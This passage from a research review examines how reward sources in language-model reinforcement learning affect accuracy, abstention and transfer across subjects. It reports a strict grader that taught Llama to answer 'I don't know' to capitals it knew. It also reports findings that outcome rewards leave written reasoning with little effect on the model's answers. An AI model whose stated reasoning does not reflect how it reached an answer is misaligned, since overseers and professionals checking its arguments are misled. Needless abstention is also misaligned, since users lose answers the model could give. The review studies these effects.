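The policy could answer or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only if the policy is right more than half the time. The table shows scores on new questions from PopQA, which covers people, places and works. These scores use the same reward, with answers graded against the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns show how many capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, the policy knew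 before training but declined to give afterwards.

| Source of the reward | Qwen's score | Llama's score | Capitals withheld, Qwen | Capitals withheld, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 | | |
| Rule-based match with the reference | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
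| Qwen3.5-9B without the reference, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without the reference, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| The policy's own vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |

For the last row, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and computed rewards without references or a grader. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, that answer was treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" was rewarded. This did nearly as well as matching answers with the references, which suggests that the policies mostly learned when to give their most common answer and when to say "I don't know".

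A comparison with the untrained policy supports this. Yue and Vance had the untrained policy answer each new question 32 times and abstain on the questions where its answers agreed least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. Policies trained with a rule-based match scored 0.8 points below this procedure on average. Policies trained with a grader that had the reference answer scored 1.0 point above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

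Some knowledge carried over to new questions. Compared with training on the policy's own vote, rule-based matching corrected a net 0.4 more answers per hundred questions, Sonnet 0.8 and the grader with the reference 1.2. These gains are very small, given that more than two-fifths of the PopQA test questions shared an answer with a training question or closely resembled one. A reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and learning one fact, such as a country's capital, does not teach the policy another.

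The experiment can't show whether a method of reasoning carries over, because the policy had to reply in a few words without explanation and so couldn't practise one. A policy might learn a reusable method, much as a physics student who learns to draw a force diagram can use it on the next problem.

### A grader's doubts about a whole category

The strict grader did more damage than the scores indicate. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 former states, none of which appeared in the training questions. Afterwards, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them. When Yue and Vance blocked those words, the trained model gave the right capital for 94% of the states it had declined to answer, so training had not erased this knowledge.

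The cause was the grader's verdicts on 12 correct answers that Llama gave during training to questions about former states. The grader rejected 11 of them, even though it rated them likely to be correct, because the strict setting accepted only answers with a probability above 0.98. For example, it gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic. To test this explanation, Yue and Vance copied a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only those 12. Llama withheld 5% of the former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected.

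Developers would probably miss this loss, because it hardly affects a policy's overall accuracy or abstention rate. A majority vote of five graders didn't prevent it, because the graders were uncertain in the same cases.

A grader with the reference avoided the loss at its normal threshold, but not when Yue and Vance made it accept only 35% of answers. A threshold that strict has to reject correct answers. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least

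1 − A/ρ

of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so accepting 35% means rejecting at least 58% of the correct answers, however much the grader knows.

Rule-based matching caused a similar failure on another dataset, NQ-open, where it rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because they did not match the short reference answers. These errors also affected how the models answered new questions. After training, Llama declined to answer 70% of them, and its score fell from 61.1 to 59.8. In four of six runs, Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything.

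Most reference-guided training doesn't reward abstaining, so a policy would have less reason to abstain. It could still learn habits about the form of its answers. In all eight runs with a grader that favoured long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions too. Ma and colleagues' penalty for answers longer than the reference might make a policy terse on questions where a user wants detail.

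### Other exams and other subjects

Gains often shrink on a different exam. For example, Su and colleagues' grader had a smaller lead over rules outside ExamQA. The medical models improved on several exams, but nearly all were multiple-choice.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer between mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a program does without running it). Their dataset, Guru, takes its science questions from WebInstruct-verified. Ma and colleagues' 1.5B grader supplied the reward for science, and programs checked the answers in the other fields. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 examples from one field at a time and tested each resulting model on all six fields.

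The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training questions came from other fields. They hardly improved at logic, simulation and tables in this way, though the larger model made a modest gain on tables. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that almost any training could bring this knowledge out. Training on other fields raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests much more than on hard ones such as AIME.

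Training on a mixture of all six fields worked about as well for each field as training on that field alone, and sometimes better. But the mixture had 18,000 examples, six times as many as each single-field run.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained a 7B model on their full dataset and compared it with other 7B models. Their table can also be used to compare Ma and colleagues' multi-subject General-Reasoner with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which focuses on mathematics.

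| Test | General-Reasoner | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Guru |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 38.6 | 37.6 | 40.8 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 30.6 | 29.8 | 31.8 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 34.3 | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 61.1 | 67.4 | 82.6 |
| HiTab (tables) | 54.4 | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 39.4 |

General-Reasoner was only about a point ahead of the maths model in science and across academic subjects, and behind it on financial calculations. The two projects used different training recipes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training questions. But it offers little evidence that training on many exam subjects makes a model better at reasoning in general. Guru's large leads are on code, table and logic tasks, which it was trained on.

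Selecting hard questions can also reduce transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the 7B model either on all their maths problems or mainly on the hard ones. Training on the hard set raised its AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7, but it scored 73.1 on HumanEval, compared with 82.3 after training on the full set. Several free-form training datasets also leave out easy questions.

### When training on one subject hurts another

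*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 published models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 elsewhere, but results varied widely. Ten of the 18 improved in their own field and six improved outside it. One 7B coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14B version gained about 25 in both.

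The 18 models differ in too many ways to show what caused these changes, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5B model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained each copy on 40,000 questions from a single field: mathematics, code or what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning. The knowledge-intensive questions came from Su and colleagues' multi-subject set, with mathematics and simple recall questions removed.

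The maths and code copies improved in their own fields and got worse outside them. The third copy improved on maths but got worse on the tests of medicine, law, finance and fact-checking, even though these fields were the closest to its training. Hu and colleagues argue that maths problems share a common structure, while a legal question and a medical one may have little in common.

This result casts doubt on the hope that exam questions from many subjects will teach general expertise. But it comes from a single 1.5B model, and Ma and colleagues' larger models improved on MMLU-Pro after similar training. A model that small may lack the facts that medical and legal questions need, which a reward can't supply.

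The order of subjects also matters. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions each from mathematics, science and logic. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the results for three subjects.

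| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Forgetting explains the low science score in the third row, but not the low logic score, because the model was trained on logic last. The earlier training must have left the model less able to learn logic. Mixing the subjects avoided most of these problems.

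The same training can have opposite effects on two models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Here are some of the models' scores before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
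| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Some of these changes are tiny. Gemma answered about four fewer questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, and neither model's scores on healthcare exams changed much. The planning and tool-use results are harder to dismiss.

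To explain such differences, Cheng, Huang and colleagues treat an answer as two steps: the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. In their simplified theory, training keeps the strategies that it favours, in their original proportions, and eliminates the rest. If every suitable strategy leads to a right answer, the new success rate is

probability of strategies that are both favoured and suitable ÷ probability of all favoured strategies

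where both probabilities come from the untrained model. Suppose it approaches a planning question by writing equations half the time, by trial and error 30% of the time and by working backwards 20% of the time, and only the last two work. It starts with a success rate of 50%. If maths training favours equations and trial and error, the rate falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 38%. If training favours the two strategies that work, it rises to 100%. A model with different habits at the start could move the other way after the same training.

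A simpler possibility is that Qwen had more to gain from learning how to present an answer. It started as a base model, with no training in following instructions, whereas Gemma had already been trained as an assistant.

### Other explanations for higher scores

A model's benchmark score can rise just because it learns the answer format. Suppose a model can work out 40% of the answers, but only a quarter of its responses put the answer where the software can find it. It scores 10%. If training raises that share to 95% and teaches the model nothing else, its score rises to 38%.

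Learning the answer format probably contributed to the gain in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their untrained model scored between 8% and 11% on four-option science questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on mathematics raised the score to 19.6%, which they count as transfer, although it is still worse than guessing. Format can explain losses too. One financial model in Hu and colleagues' study fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, whose answers are yes, no or maybe, but always answering "yes" would score much higher than either.

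Comparing two rewards on the same base model is safer than comparing a trained model with an untrained one, because both trained models have a chance to learn the format. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the graders' small leads over rules are therefore better evidence about grading than the much larger gains over the untrained model.

**Using abilities the model already had.** If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

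1 − (1 − p)^N

To test whether training creates new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable, researchers can give a model many attempts at each problem. With 1,024 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a problem at least once even if it succeeds only 1% of the time. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, maths training raised Qwen's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On this test, the untrained model could already solve nearly every problem that the trained one could.

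The pattern has exceptions. On BoxNet, a task the untrained Qwen rarely solved, training raised both figures, from 3.8% to 9.9% and from 34% to 51%. Guru's policies also solved logic puzzles that their base models failed to solve in many attempts. Multiple-choice benchmarks can't test for this, because a model that guesses 1,024 times will almost certainly hit the right option. With that many attempts, the untrained Qwen reached 100% on GPQA-Diamond.

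Making an existing ability dependable is still valuable, because a doctor who asks a question once does not benefit from a correct answer that would have appeared on the 300th attempt. But we should expect less from this in subjects where the base model knows little.

Even random rewards can raise a model's maths scores, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Cheng, Hao and colleagues note that such effects are strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. Since nearly all training studies use Qwen, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the references or the grader caused the gain. Training a policy with shuffled references would be a simple control, but few projects outside mathematics report one.

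A model may already have seen web questions and old exams in the text it learned from. Cheng, Hao and colleagues had a weak and a strong model attempt their training questions. On some questions the weak model matched the stored answer more often, and that answer was often wrong. They suspect that the weak model had memorised these faulty question-answer pairs. Contamination raises scores before reinforcement learning as well as after, so it can't by itself explain an improvement, but reinforcement learning could make memorised answers easier to retrieve. Testing on questions written after the model's training data was collected would show whether the gains depend on memorised answers.

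### Correct answers and sound reasoning

Transfer would be easier to trust if the policy's reasoning showed how it reached its answers, but rewarding the final answer doesn't ensure this. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with rule-based rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after training.

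The first is whether the reasoning affects the answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token and recorded how likely the model was to give its final answer at that point:

importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after k tokens of reasoning, p_T is the probability after all the reasoning, and JS measures how far apart the two are. If a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 90% before it starts to reason and throughout its reasoning, the importance is 0, because nothing it wrote about the heart tracing changed that probability.

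The other property is sufficiency, which means that the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o-mini answered from the reasoning with the original answer removed, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, a policy trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much. The model had learned to get the answer on these tasks without relying on the reasoning it wrote.

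The models were small and the tasks had exact answers, so the rates may not hold for diagnoses or legal questions. The problem could be worse there, because people are more likely to rely on the explanation. A lawyer who checks a model's argument before using its conclusion gains little protection if the model didn't use that argument to reach the conclusion. The measure of sufficiency is also lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing.

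In these experiments, training on a small set of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning raised both properties. Adding the properties to the reward also raised them and kept accuracy at the same level. A medical or legal project could adopt either method without changing how it grades the final answer.

### Professional work

Professional work often starts with finding the relevant facts. In AA-Briefcase, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, models carry out projects that would span several weeks, using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. The stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

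Finance and law look especially hard in a second test, SemiAnalysis's GDPx, which allows up to eight hours per task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a best overall score of 12%, with nearly every model scoring 0% in those two fields. One finance task requires searching about 2,000 files on a mock company takeover. Both tests are strict, since work can be useful without meeting every requirement.

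Scores this low show that success on exams doesn't guarantee success at work, but reference-guided rewards may still help. The models on these leaderboards went through many kinds of training, and there is no version of Claude Fable 5 with just one kind removed for comparison. Reference-guided rewards might have raised a score from 1% to 3%, or had no effect.

A before-and-after test would be more informative, and suitable tasks exist. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers worked on a series of realistic projects for five to ten days each, then wrote tasks based on the material. Researchers could test a model on these tasks before and after training it on finance or law questions, with everything else unchanged.

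The closest result in medicine comes from Dai and colleagues, whose model's score on the physician-written HealthBench Professional barely changed after training on rare diagnoses, but that benchmark still tests written answers. Developers evaluated their medical models on exams, hospital records, published cases and simulated patients, none of which shows what happens when a doctor reads the answer and decides whether to believe it.

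Testing whether the gains carry over to medical practice would require a trial in which doctors diagnose new cases using one of two models, identical except for the reward used in training, without knowing which one they have. The trial should compare the number of correct diagnoses and, just as important, how often the model's answer led doctors to abandon a correct one. A model trained to give one short, definite answer may word its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones.
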